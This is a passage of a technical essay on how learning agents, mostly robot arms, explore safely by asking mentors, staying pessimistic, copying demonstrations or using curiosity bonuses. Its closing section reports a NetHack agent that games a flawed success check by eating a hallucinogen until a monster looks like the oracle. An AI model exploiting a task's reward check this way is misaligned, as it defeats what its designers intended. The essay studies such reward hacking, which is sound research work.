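Suppose one of these courses of action has at least an ε chance of destroying the arm each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.01, that is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000. The agent will eventually destroy itself unless it first loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation. A slightly weaker result holds for the weak form of the standard.

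The theorem does not predict how soon the accident will happen. It also applies only to agents that meet the standard, and the robots that learned from curiosity bonuses in earlier experiments were not guaranteed to meet it. Nor does it apply to an agent that gives up on exploration. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, an agent can collect a reward of 0.5 at every step or try an action that may start paying 1 at some unknown time. After a failed try at step 100, the chance that the action will ever pay is only about 1%, so by its own beliefs the agent does best to stop trying. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, as one of them never tested whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, though he wondered about it as a child.

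### Letting the mentor explore

The proposed remedies can be compared using one example with invented numbers. A robot arm finds an unfamiliar drawer and has two models of it. In the first, which has a weight of 0.9, the drawer is sound and pulling it is worth 0.8. In the second, which has a weight of 0.1, the drawer is fragile, and pulling breaks it and is worth 0. Leaving the drawer shut is worth 0.3 in both models. An agent that maximises expected reward pulls the drawer, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 is more than 0.3, and accepts a 10% chance of breaking it.

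Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor act. It keeps weighted models of the world and of the mentor's policy, and calculates how much it would expect these weights to change if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

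If Mentee's models include the true world and the mentor's real policy, Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. This probability falls because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

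However, only Mentee's exploration is safe, not its pursuit of reward. Whenever it did not hand over to the mentor, it would pull the unfamiliar drawer, because 0.72 is more than 0.3. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that generalises badly could destroy itself by pursuing reward in this way.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is also cautious when it pursues reward. At every step it does the following:

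1. It ranks its models of the world by weight and keeps the most likely ones until their total weight exceeds a limit β.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value, meaning its value in whichever of these models is least favourable to it.
3. It picks one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
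4. It defers to the real mentor if this figure beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0.

With β at 0.95, the arm at the unfamiliar drawer keeps both models, because the sound model has a weight of only 0.9. The worst case is 0 for pulling and 0.3 for leaving the drawer shut, so the arm leaves it shut.

The arm may still ask the mentor. Suppose it considers the mentor equally likely to pull the drawer or leave it. With a probability of 0.45, it picks the possibility that the drawer is sound and the mentor pulls it, which gives a figure of 0.8. If the random margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it is below the 0.5 difference a quarter of the time, so the arm asks on about 11% of steps. If every available action had a worst case of 0, the arm would always ask. With β at 0.8, it would consider only the possibility that the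 drawer is sound, and would pull without asking.

This agent has the same two long-run guarantees as Mentee, on similar assumptions, and a safety guarantee as well. Take any event that has not yet happened, such as the drawer breaking. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time by its own choice is at least:

1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the starting weight of a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model, and any action that would cause the event has a worst case of 0. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it, provided the agent's set of models includes one that detects it.

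But w may be tiny. If it is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action, which should raise the weights of accurate models. The guarantee also covers harmless events, so a very pessimistic agent would leave many useful new actions to its mentor. The calculations are feasible only with very simple sets of models, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

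### Asking when models of the demonstrator disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) leave out reward altogether. Their agent tries only to act as a demonstrator would, and it learns on the job in a world that never resets. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent uses what is left over to ask:

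P(ask) = 1 − Σ (lowest probability of each action)

Suppose one model gives probability 1 to the demonstrator pulling the unfamiliar drawer, and the other gives probability 1 to the demonstrator leaving it shut. The lowest probability for each action is then 0, so the arm always asks. After some answers, the models might give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 to pulling the drawer, and 0.1 and 0.3 to leaving it shut. The arm would then pull the drawer with probability 0.7, leave it shut with probability 0.1 and ask with probability 0.2.

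The proofs assume that one of the models is exactly right. The designers also have to set a limit, α, on how unlikely a model can become before the agent ignores it, and α must be well below the correct model's starting weight. With high probability, the agent then asks for help less and less often, and events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the agent in charge.

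Cohen and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated travel agency, where it chose restaurant features for three fussy clients. A client left if the recommendations clearly did not follow the client's tastes. The agent began with about half a million models of the human adviser. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client ever left.

This result is better than the proofs guarantee. They limit the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over the agent's lifetime. With this test's settings and equal starting weights, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which places no real constraint on a test of 32,768 steps, because the sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway. So the proofs show that asking eventually becomes rare, but only the test suggests that this can happen soon enough to be useful.

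### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues do not use models of the world. In their setting, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. Even small risks add up, so a payoff of 0.9999 at each of 10,000 steps gives only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor's action in situation x′ is used in situation x, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice by at most:

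L × (distance between x and x′)

The assumption that L is a fixed number is not enough by itself to prevent a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them.

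They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Their agent then works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to update these weights.
2. At other times, it picks a policy in proportion to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
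3. It finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

If the distance limit is 0.2 and the most similar drawer the mentor has pulled is at a distance of 0.5, the arm asks the mentor, even if it is 90% sure the unfamiliar drawer is sound.

As the number of steps T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor falls to zero. But the rates depend heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, and the added risk of catastrophe is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)). For a million steps and one feature, these limits are 100,000 questions and an added risk of 0.01. With ten features, far fewer than a camera image usually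 needs, the limits are about 720,000 questions and an added risk of 0.52.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to agents that have to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and then acts separately. An agent that breaks the drawer keeps earning less than a mentor whose drawer is intact, so the comparison penalizes past mistakes, unlike asymptotic optimality. Under the paper's assumptions, both the average loss per step and the rate of asking for help fall to zero, without any resets.

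### Robots that ask for help

Practical systems use simpler measures of uncertainty. An early example is KnowNo, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), in which a large language model proposes several next steps for a robot and conformal prediction is used to decide which to keep. The designers collect situations in which they know the right option, then choose a score threshold that would have kept the right option in, say, 85% of them. In a new situation, the robot acts if only one option scores above the threshold and asks for help if several do.

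For the instruction "open the drawer", a model might score the middle drawer at 0.5, the upper one at 0.4 and the lower one at 0.1. The middle and upper drawers both score above a threshold of 0.3, so the robot asks which drawer the person means.

KnowNo checks the plan, but a robot may also need help because its grip is failing. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a second network to track the uncertainty in a vision-language-action model's outputs over time and predict when the robot needs help. Detailed training labels gave the most reliable results. Conformal prediction was a useful baseline, but the experiments suggested that policies that act over many steps need methods designed for them.

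Asking a mentor can clear up an ambiguous instruction, but the answer will not give a robot a skill it lacks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) distinguishes clear instructions, ambiguous ones and those the robot cannot carry out. A well-calibrated robot should ask often about ambiguous instructions and seldom about the other two kinds. The robot generates ten candidate movements, and a vision-language model compares descriptions of their predicted results with the instruction. In the experiments, run in simulation and on hardware tasks with a cup and a block, the target was to keep the right option among those selected 85% of the time. A robot that meets this target may still leave out the right option in 15% of cases, and if the only option left is wrong, it will act on it without asking.

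*VLAConf* (2026) examines the trade-off between help and success in 300 simulated rollouts across ten tasks. Low confidence could trigger one handover during a rollout to an expert policy, which briefly took control and then gave it back. The analysis compared this trigger with others at help rates of about 10%, 20% and 30%. It included a random trigger because an expert may raise the success rate even when it takes over at arbitrary moments. But the analysis selected rollouts for help by looking at recordings of complete attempts and ranking them by their highest estimated risk. A real robot has to decide before it knows how the attempt will unfold, so *VLAConf* treats the result as a retrospective analysis, not a test of deployment.

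### The cost and quality of mentors

Answering questions takes up the mentor's time, and someone who has just bought a household robot may not care that its questions will eventually become rare. The number of interruptions may also matter more than the number of questions. In their paper on imitation, Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues that leaves the mentor in charge until the estimated error falls well below the level that triggered the request for help. The mentor controls more steps in total but is interrupted less often.

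A mentor can also be wrong. The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may satisfy them and still cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such mentor exists.

Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor who chooses actions is more reliable than one who only watches and intervenes. A person may not recognise that a complicated sequence of movements is dangerous, even though they would never perform it. This advantage is smaller if the mentor takes over halfway through a task, because the agent may already have pulled the drawer partly off its runners and left the mentor with an unfamiliar problem.

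### When the agent is confidently wrong

The most serious weakness is that an agent asks for help only if it detects a reason to. Suppose two drawers look identical but one has a cracked runner. A robot arm that measures similarity by appearance will treat the cracked drawer as familiar and pull it without asking. A pessimistic arm will do the same if none of its models includes a cracked runner.

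The proofs rule out such cases by assuming that the agent's models include the true world or the real demonstrator, or that similar situations call for similar actions. Cohen and colleagues accept that no computer model will match a human demonstrator exactly, but hope that a close approximation would be enough.

Designers can make an agent more cautious by raising β, lowering α or reducing the distance at which a situation counts as unfamiliar. The agent will then ask more often, but this will not help if neither its models nor its sensors can distinguish the dangerous drawer from a safe one.

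### Whether deference limits skill

An agent that defers to a mentor might never become better than the mentor. This limit is intentional for an imitator, but the other agents can do better. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. Their agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

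The mentor in that example already takes the better action on half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. An agent that relies on mentors may never learn an action that no mentor takes. A robot that followed the most cautious of these rules might never have learned to wiggle an Ethernet connector into its port, which Xu and colleagues' robot discovered without a demonstration.

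*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a learner can do far better than a poor expert if it is free to depart from the expert's advice. In a simulation, a point had to cross a slippery lake in which a third of the cells were holes. The expert planned the shortest route without allowing for slipping, and never reached the goal. The learner kept to the general route but learned to avoid the holes, and reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes. Three other methods that used the same expert reached it in 28%, 4% and 0% of episodes, and a standard algorithm with no expert never left the start.

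But falling into a hole only ended the episode, so the learner could try again. A robot that cannot reset its surroundings would have to learn where the holes are without falling into them, and an expert that always falls in would not help it do that.

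## Whether curiosity and copying help or hinder each other

A learner that copies an expert also has to depart from the expert's route where the route is wrong, so most agents need some mix of copying and exploring. Researchers disagree about whether the two help or hinder each other.

Some researchers expect curiosity and copying to help each other. For example, when a person opens the middle drawer, a robot arm learns that drawers open, and curiosity leads it to try the others. Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration*, argue that a learner may keep exploring, for its own sake, an activity it would never have found without a teacher.

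The other side expects the two to interfere with each other. Copying keeps the arm's attempts close to what it has seen, so it may never discover what nobody showed it. Curiosity may also lead the arm away from the demonstration, because a movement stops being new once the arm has copied it many times.

### Demonstrations that open up new ground

The clearest evidence that curiosity and copying help each other comes from SGIM-D, a forerunner of SGIM-ACTS in which demonstrations arrive at fixed intervals instead of when the learner asks. *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2014) tested it on a simulated six-joint arm with a fishing rod. The arm had to learn to drop the float at any point it could reach on the water. Each movement depended on 25 numbers, four for each joint and one for the duration. The line was a chain of 30 segments,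 and repeating a movement did not always put the float in the same place.

Each run lasted 5,000 movements, with a demonstration after every 30. The arm responded to a demonstration in three steps:

1. It recorded the place where the float landed as a possible goal.
2. It repeated the movement a few times with small random changes.
3. It went back to choosing its own goals, favouring parts of the water where its accuracy was changing.

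One of the researchers gave the demonstrations by moving a real arm that controlled the simulated one. Nguyen and Oudeyer then measured how close each learner could get to 358 test points. A learner that only watched did worse than one that moved at random. Curiosity alone and copying alone were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat random movement. SGIM-D did best, with about half the error of random movement.

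Demonstrations helped partly because most random movements drop the float near the same spot, and reaching other areas takes quite specific movements. In the 2011 experiment, where a demonstration came only once every 150 movements, SGIM-D thoroughly explored a region of the water that both the random learner and the curious one left unexplored.

Demonstrations also showed the learner where progress was possible. When Nguyen and Oudeyer let the arm set goals in an area 10,000 times larger, most of it out of reach, the purely curious learner spread its goals across the whole area and its error rose, while SGIM-D kept its goals near the reachable water and stayed accurate. In *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space*, Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011) had already found that the advantage over curiosity alone grew when they made the space 20 times larger.

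Some of this benefit came from narrowing the search, which is what the other side worries about. The person's movements were harder for the arm to reproduce than demonstrations taken from earlier robot learners, and the learner that only watched did worse with them, but SGIM-D did slightly better. Nguyen and Oudeyer attribute this to the person's movements being similar to one another in shape, which directed the arm to a small family of movements it could easily vary.

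The teacher's behaviour, however, helped curiosity and copying work together. Each demonstration came from a part of the water that the learner had explored least, which counteracted any narrowing of the goals. A person who always cast to the same spot might have narrowed them. In the 2011 papers, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed an all-knowing teacher and had not tested a biased one.

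### Exploring first and copying afterwards

Curiosity can also make later copying possible. In *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation* (Pathak, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2018), a robot explores without a task and learns which actions lead from one camera image to another. To train this skill, it treats images from its own past as goals and the actions it took as the answers. A person then demonstrates a task as a series of images, with no record of the actions. The robot tries to reach each image in turn, so it emulates the demonstrated results rather than mimicking the person's movements.

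A Baxter robot learned from about 60,000 random attempts to pick up and move a rope, none of which produced a knot. When it was later shown images of a person tying a knot, it tied one in 60% of trials, compared with 36% for an earlier method. Pathak and colleagues had changed the training so that it no longer penalised an action that differed from the recorded one if it led to the same result. Both methods used the same data, so the improvement did not come from better exploration.

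They tested the effect of curiosity in VizDoom, a simulated 3D world. One set of agents learned from random exploration and another from exploration driven by a curiosity bonus. Both then had to follow routes that people had demonstrated. The table gives the median share of a route that the agents completed with the full method, and an efficiency score that compares their number of steps with the demonstrator's.

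| Test | Completed, random exploration | Completed, curiosity | Efficiency, random exploration | Efficiency, curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same map and textures | 68.9% | 78.2% | 53.9% | 67.0% |
| Same map, new textures | 32.4% | 49.4% | 47.4% | 26.9% |
| New map and textures | 39.1% | 47.1% | 30.4% | 24.1% |

Curiosity helped the agents get further in every test, and the gains were larger than the margins of error in the two unfamiliar settings. But efficiency fell in both of those settings, possibly because the agents were reaching later and harder parts of the route and wasting more steps there.

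The physical robots in these experiments explored at random rather than out of curiosity. A wheeled robot that learned this way on two floors of a building reached a target on another floor in 6 of 8 trials, given a single image of the target. It could not find targets in other rooms without intermediate images, and Pathak and colleagues point out that it had almost never moved from one room to another while exploring at random. They suggest curiosity would have led it to do so, but they did not test this on the robot.

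In more recent work, agents also practise on their own before they imitate. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) describes agents that set their own goals and practised reaching them without rewards or demonstrations. Given one demonstration, such an agent infers which final state the demonstrator wanted and tries to reach it. The method outperformed earlier methods of this kind on simulated control tasks. It relies on a single state to describe the task, which is enough for opening a drawer but not for opening it without scratching the cabinet.

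### A curiosity reward made from a demonstration

*Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (Yu, Lyu and Tsang, 2020) uses curiosity to help a learner outdo its demonstrator. Its method, GIRIL, starts from one recording of an Atari game, up to the point where the player loses its first life. The method trains a model on this recording to predict the next image from the current image and the action. The learner then plays without seeing the score, and its reward is the model's prediction error.

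The table compares average scores over five training runs. "Expert" is the demonstrator's average over whole games, and "ordinary curiosity" is a learner whose reward came from Pathak and colleagues' Intrinsic Curiosity Module, trained on the same recording.

| Game | Recording | Expert | Ordinary curiosity | GIRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 600 | 734 | 669 | 993 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 2,448 | 2,557 | 3,202 |
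| Breakout | 305 | 346 | 369 | 427 |
| Q*bert | 8,150 | 13,442 | 30,071 | 42,706 |
| Seaquest | 440 | 1,899 | 898 | 2,022 |
| Kung Fu Master | 6,500 | 23,489 | 17,292 | 23,544 |

GIRIL beat the expert in all six games, though barely in Kung Fu Master. Behaviour cloning from the same recording scored lower than GIRIL in every game, with 298 points in Q*bert. The expert, however, was another program that had trained on the game's score for 10 million steps, while GIRIL's learner trained for 50 million. On two simulated balancing tasks, GIRIL came close to the demonstrator's score but did not beat it.

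It is also unclear how much the demonstration contributed. The reward is highest where the model predicts badly, often where the demonstrator never went, so it does not directly favour copying. It may work because doing well in these games leads to new images, as it did for Burda and colleagues' agents, which had no demonstrations. Yu and colleagues' main comparison does not include a curious learner without a demonstration, which would have shown whether one was needed.

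A robot arm with this reward might earn little for opening the drawer as demonstrated and more for pulling it off its runners. Curiosity would then draw the arm away from the demonstration. Whether that helped would depend on whether the designers wanted the arm to do anything that wasn't demonstrated.

### What a better-informed teacher leaves out

Copying can fail even when the teacher performs perfectly. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, studied teachers who know something that the learner cannot see. Such a teacher has no reason to look for that information, so its demonstrations never show the learner how to find it. In a later example, Shenfeld and colleagues' Tiger Door maze, the teacher never presses the button that the student needs.

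Weihs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a room of poisoned doors. Suppose there are four:

- Door 1 opens with a code that is always the same, and gives a reward of 1. A wrong code gives 0.
- Doors 2, 3 and 4 open without a code. One of them gives 2 and the others give −2, and the good door changes at random between episodes.

The teacher knows which door is good and opens it every time. The learner sees three identical doors, and in its training data the right answer is each of them a third of the time. If it copies as well as it can, it picks one at random and earns an average of:

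(2 − 2 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.67

The learner would do better to work out the code for door 1 and earn a reward of 1 every time, but the teacher never touches that door. Practice after copying may not help either, because the learner first has to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance. If the code had ten symbols with three possibilities for each, a random guess would be right about once in 59,000 tries.

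Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's policy and the best copy the learner can make the imitation gap. They show that perfect copying produces an average:

π_copy(o) = E[ π_teacher(s) | the learner observes o ]

The learner's policy for an observation o is the average of what the teacher would do in all the states that look like o. That average can work badly even when each of the teacher's actions is right. For example, a learner that can see only one step ahead might start in the middle of a corridor, with a goal ten steps away at either the left or the right end. The teacher always walks straight to the goal. A perfect copy of the teacher steps left or right at random until it can see an end, and needs about 91 steps on average to reach the goal. A learner that picked one direction and turned back if it was wrong would need about 19.

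### Copying only where it is possible

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, decides state by state how much the learner should imitate:

loss = w(s) × (imitation loss) + (1 − w(s)) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

w(s) = exp(−α·d(s))

ADVISOR sets the weight w by training an auxiliary policy solely to imitate the teacher, using only what the learner can see. The weight falls as the distance d between the teacher's choice of action and this policy's prediction grows, and α determines how quickly it falls. When the auxiliary policy can predict the teacher's actions, the learner can copy them, so w is close to 1. A large distance means the teacher is probably using information hidden from the learner, so the learner relies on task reward.

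If the teacher always picks one action, the distance that Weihs and colleagues used makes w equal to the probability that the auxiliary policy gives to that action, raised to the power α. Suppose α is 4. If the auxiliary policy gives a 95% probability to the teacher reaching for a drawer handle, w is about 0.81. At the three identical doors, it can give the right door a probability of only a third, so w is about 0.01, and the learner is almost free to try codes on door 1.

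Weihs and colleagues compared ADVISOR with other training methods on 13 tasks. The table includes the poisoned doors task and two tasks in realistic simulated buildings.

| Training | Poisoned doors, average reward | Reach a given position | Find a kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation alone | −0.59 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Both, without ADVISOR | −0.17 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
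| ADVISOR | 1 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

The object search results are good evidence that copying can hinder a learner even in tasks that weren't designed to show this. Adding imitation at a fixed weight lowered the final success rate from 31.6% to 19.8%, probably because the teacher knows where the object is and so never needs to look around. ADVISOR removed most of the harm but ended slightly below task reward alone. It learned much faster, though, reaching 22.7% after a tenth of the training, compared with 11.1% for task reward alone.

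ADVISOR also worked well with a teacher that gave random advice near the goal. With this teacher, it scored 0.94 out of 1 in a maze with lava, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The auxiliary policy cannot predict random advice, so the weight on imitation falls near the goal too.

These experiments show that imitation can suppress exploration that a learner needs. They combined imitation with task reward but included no curiosity bonus, so they don't show how a curious learner would respond. A novelty bonus might lead the learner to try more codes on door 1, or the bonus might wear off long before the learner found the right code.

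### Preschoolers and a toy

Teaching can narrow exploration in children too. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy with several functions that were not obvious. Glessmer (2015) recounts in *Can there be "too much" instruction?* that the 85 children were in four groups. In the first, an adult said she would show how her toy worked, demonstrated one function and said, "This is how my toy works!" The second group saw a similar lesson that broke off early. In the third, the adult seemed unfamiliar with the toy. The fourth group saw no demonstration.

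*Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* reports that the children who had a full lesson focused almost entirely on the function they had seen, while those without a demonstration were more likely to find others. Bonawitz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the taught children also wasted less effort on irrelevant actions.

The children may have been reasoning sensibly. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy does more than one thing. A helpful adult who knew of other functions would probably show them, so suppose she would stop after one only 20% of the time. If she does stop after one, the chance that there are more falls to:

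(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

An adult who found the function by accident gives the child no such evidence, so the chance stays at 50% and exploring is still worthwhile.

In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) found that when an adult used the signals of teaching but let preschoolers discover for themselves how a toy worked, the children's later exploration was not restricted. An adult's wording may also affect how much children copy. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes research in which children were more likely to copy unnecessary actions after hearing "this is how we do it" than "this is how she always does it".

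The comparison with robots is only loose. If the demonstrator opens only one drawer, a cloned policy leaves the others closed because its training data contain no examples of opening them, not because it infers why the demonstrator stopped. Changing the wording would not make it explore more. If the owner wants only the middle drawer open, this limitation may even be useful.

### Copying one's own best attempts

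An agent can also copy itself. In self-imitation learning, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues introduced in 2018, the agent stores its past attempts and learns again from those that went better than expected. In simplified form, the loss for a stored action is:

loss = −log π(a | s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

R is the return that followed the action, and V(s) is the return the agent now expects from that state. If V(s) is 0.2 and R is 1, training makes the action more likely, with a strength of 0.8. If R is 0, the strength is zero and the attempt has no effect. The arm can therefore keep learning from a rare success long after it happened, which is valuable when rewards are sparse.

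Ignoring failures also makes the agent vulnerable to luck. Suppose a quicker opening earns a higher reward. A steady pull always earns 1, while a sharp jerk earns 4 one time in ten and otherwise jams the drawer and earns nothing, for an average of 0.4. If the arm expects 0.8, the average strength per attempt is:

steady pull: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

sharp jerk: 0.1 × (4 − 0.8) = 0.32

Self-imitation therefore favours the jerk, although a jerk is worth less than half as much as a steady pull. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which usually runs alongside self-imitation, does learn from the jams and may correct this. But if the arm's first success came from a jerk, it may jerk so often that it seldom tries a steady pull.

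Curiosity could help break such a habit, because the bonus for a movement shrinks as the arm repeats it. But curiosity could also make the problem worse if the stored returns included the bonus, because the arm would keep copying attempts that scored well only because they were new. Storing only the task reward avoids this.

Self-reward can also reinforce a mistake, because the agent may store a failed attempt that the judge wrongly marked as a success. Wu and colleagues' robots, for example, got worse at the drawer task when an untrained judge chose which of their own attempts to imitate.

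### An experiment that could settle the question

SGIM-D beat both curiosity alone and copying alone, but this does not show that either made the other more effective. Two useful methods can do better together simply because each contributes something. To find out whether they help each other, an experiment needs four learners, with the same number of attempts and the same demonstrations where they get any. One would have neither source, one only curiosity, one only copying and one both. The quantity of interest is:

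interaction = (both − copying only) − (curiosity only − neither)

A positive result means curiosity adds more when the learner also has demonstrations, and a negative result means it adds less. Recent robot experiments often remove only one part. Xu and colleagues, for example, removed the penalty for departing from the copied policy and saw performance fall, but their comparison did not include a curiosity bonus.

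The fishing experiment included all four learners but no teacher with hidden knowledge. A better test would repeat the comparison with two kinds of operator. Suppose the middle drawer has two handles, only one of which is unlocked, and the arm can find out which by tugging gently. One operator would see only what the arm sees and have to tug too. The other would know which handle was unlocked and pull it straight away. The success rates in the table are invented.

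| Operator | Neither | Curiosity only | Copying only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees what the arm sees | 5% | 20% | 50% | 75% | +10 points |
| Knows which handle is unlocked | 5% | 20% | 40% | 45% | −10 points |

If the interaction changed sign like this, both sides would be right, but about different teachers. If it were negative with both operators, the case for cooperation would be much weaker. The experimenters should also test each arm on the other drawers, which nobody demonstrated, because copying might raise success at the demonstrated task while reducing the range of other things the arm can do. The task must be hard enough that copying alone leaves room for improvement, or curiosity will seem useless regardless of its real effect.

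Such an experiment would be slow on a real robot. If success rates varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, reliably detecting an interaction of 10 points would take about 32 runs for each combination of learner and operator, or 256 in total. At five hours a run, one robot would have to practice continuously for about 53 days. It would therefore make sense to run the full comparison in simulation and use a real arm only to repeat the runs for learners that receive demonstrations.

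## Whether a fixed reward model keeps a robot on its intended goal

A robot that explores or copies still needs its attempts scored, and if nobody is watching, a reward model has to score them. Ghasemipour and colleagues froze their reward model during practice, which avoids the further problems of a changing model, but the robot's behaviour still changes. As training makes high-scoring attempts more common, it may also make the model's errors more common, so reward drift can occur even with a fixed model.

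### A bonus from a language model's preferences

In an early example, *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried to give an exploring agent some common sense. An agent that finds its first key has no experience of keys opening doors, but a language model has learned from text that they do. *Motif* tested the idea on NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The dungeon is different in every game. About 10% to 20% of the game's screens show a short message, such as "The door opens."

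Klissarov and colleagues built their bonus in three stages:

1. They collected 500,000 pairs of screens from earlier agents' games and gave the messages to the language model Llama 2. For each pair, it picked the message that suggested better play, or neither.
2. They trained a small network to give each message a score r that matched these choices:

   P(message 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) )

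3. They froze the network and turned its scores into a bonus. Messages that scored below the median earned nothing, and the rest earned:

   bonus = r / N³

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. A message with a score of 2 earns 2 the first time, 0.25 the second time and about 0.07 the third. Without this division, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to use armour and weapons that its available actions did not let it use. Klissarov and colleagues call the bonus intrinsic, but it is closer to self-reward because it scores progress in the game.

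An agent that received only this bonus got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score. It also played more like a person. The agent trained on the score killed its own pet in 99.4% of games, because doing so earned points. The agent that received only the bonus killed its pet in about 33% of games, give or take 25 percentage points.

### The hallucinated oracle

The hardest task in these experiments was to find the oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. Agents received a task reward of 50 for reaching the oracle and nothing before then. Agents that learned from the task reward alone made no meaningful progress, and adding the novelty bonus from Random Network Distillation did not help. An agent that received both the task reward and the language model's bonus succeeded in about 30% of games.

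When Klissarov and colleagues watched it play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It did the following instead:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate it, which made other monsters look like random characters from the game.
3. It stayed near another monster without attacking, even if the monster attacked first.
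4. If it survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle, and the program that checked for success ended the game and paid the reward.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". An agent may behave acceptably when it optimises either of two rewards alone, but in unintended ways when it optimises their sum. The agent trained on the bonus alone played sensibly, and the one trained on the task reward alone never discovered the hallucinogen. When trained on both, the agent learned to survive and fight from the bonus, and the task reward led it to use those skills to hallucinate.

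The task reward was flawed from the start, although the name attributes the problem to the combination. An agent that learned from the task reward alone may have seemed harmless only because it was too weak to find the flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, reports a similar explanation, that the bonus made the agent explore more deeply and so exposed it to rarer parts of the game. Under either explanation, testing each reward separately would not have revealed the problem. Converting the bonus to potential-based shaping would not have removed it either, because hallucinating the oracle earned the full task reward.

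A small change in wording did make a difference. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model, keeping almost the same meaning. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages" and asked the model to comment on its uncertainty. An agent trained with the resulting bonus went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. When the task was to maximise the game score, the two versions gave similar results. It would have been hard to predict from the two prompts that only one would lead to hallucination. Klissarov and colleagues compared only these two, so it is unclear how often a change in wording would help.

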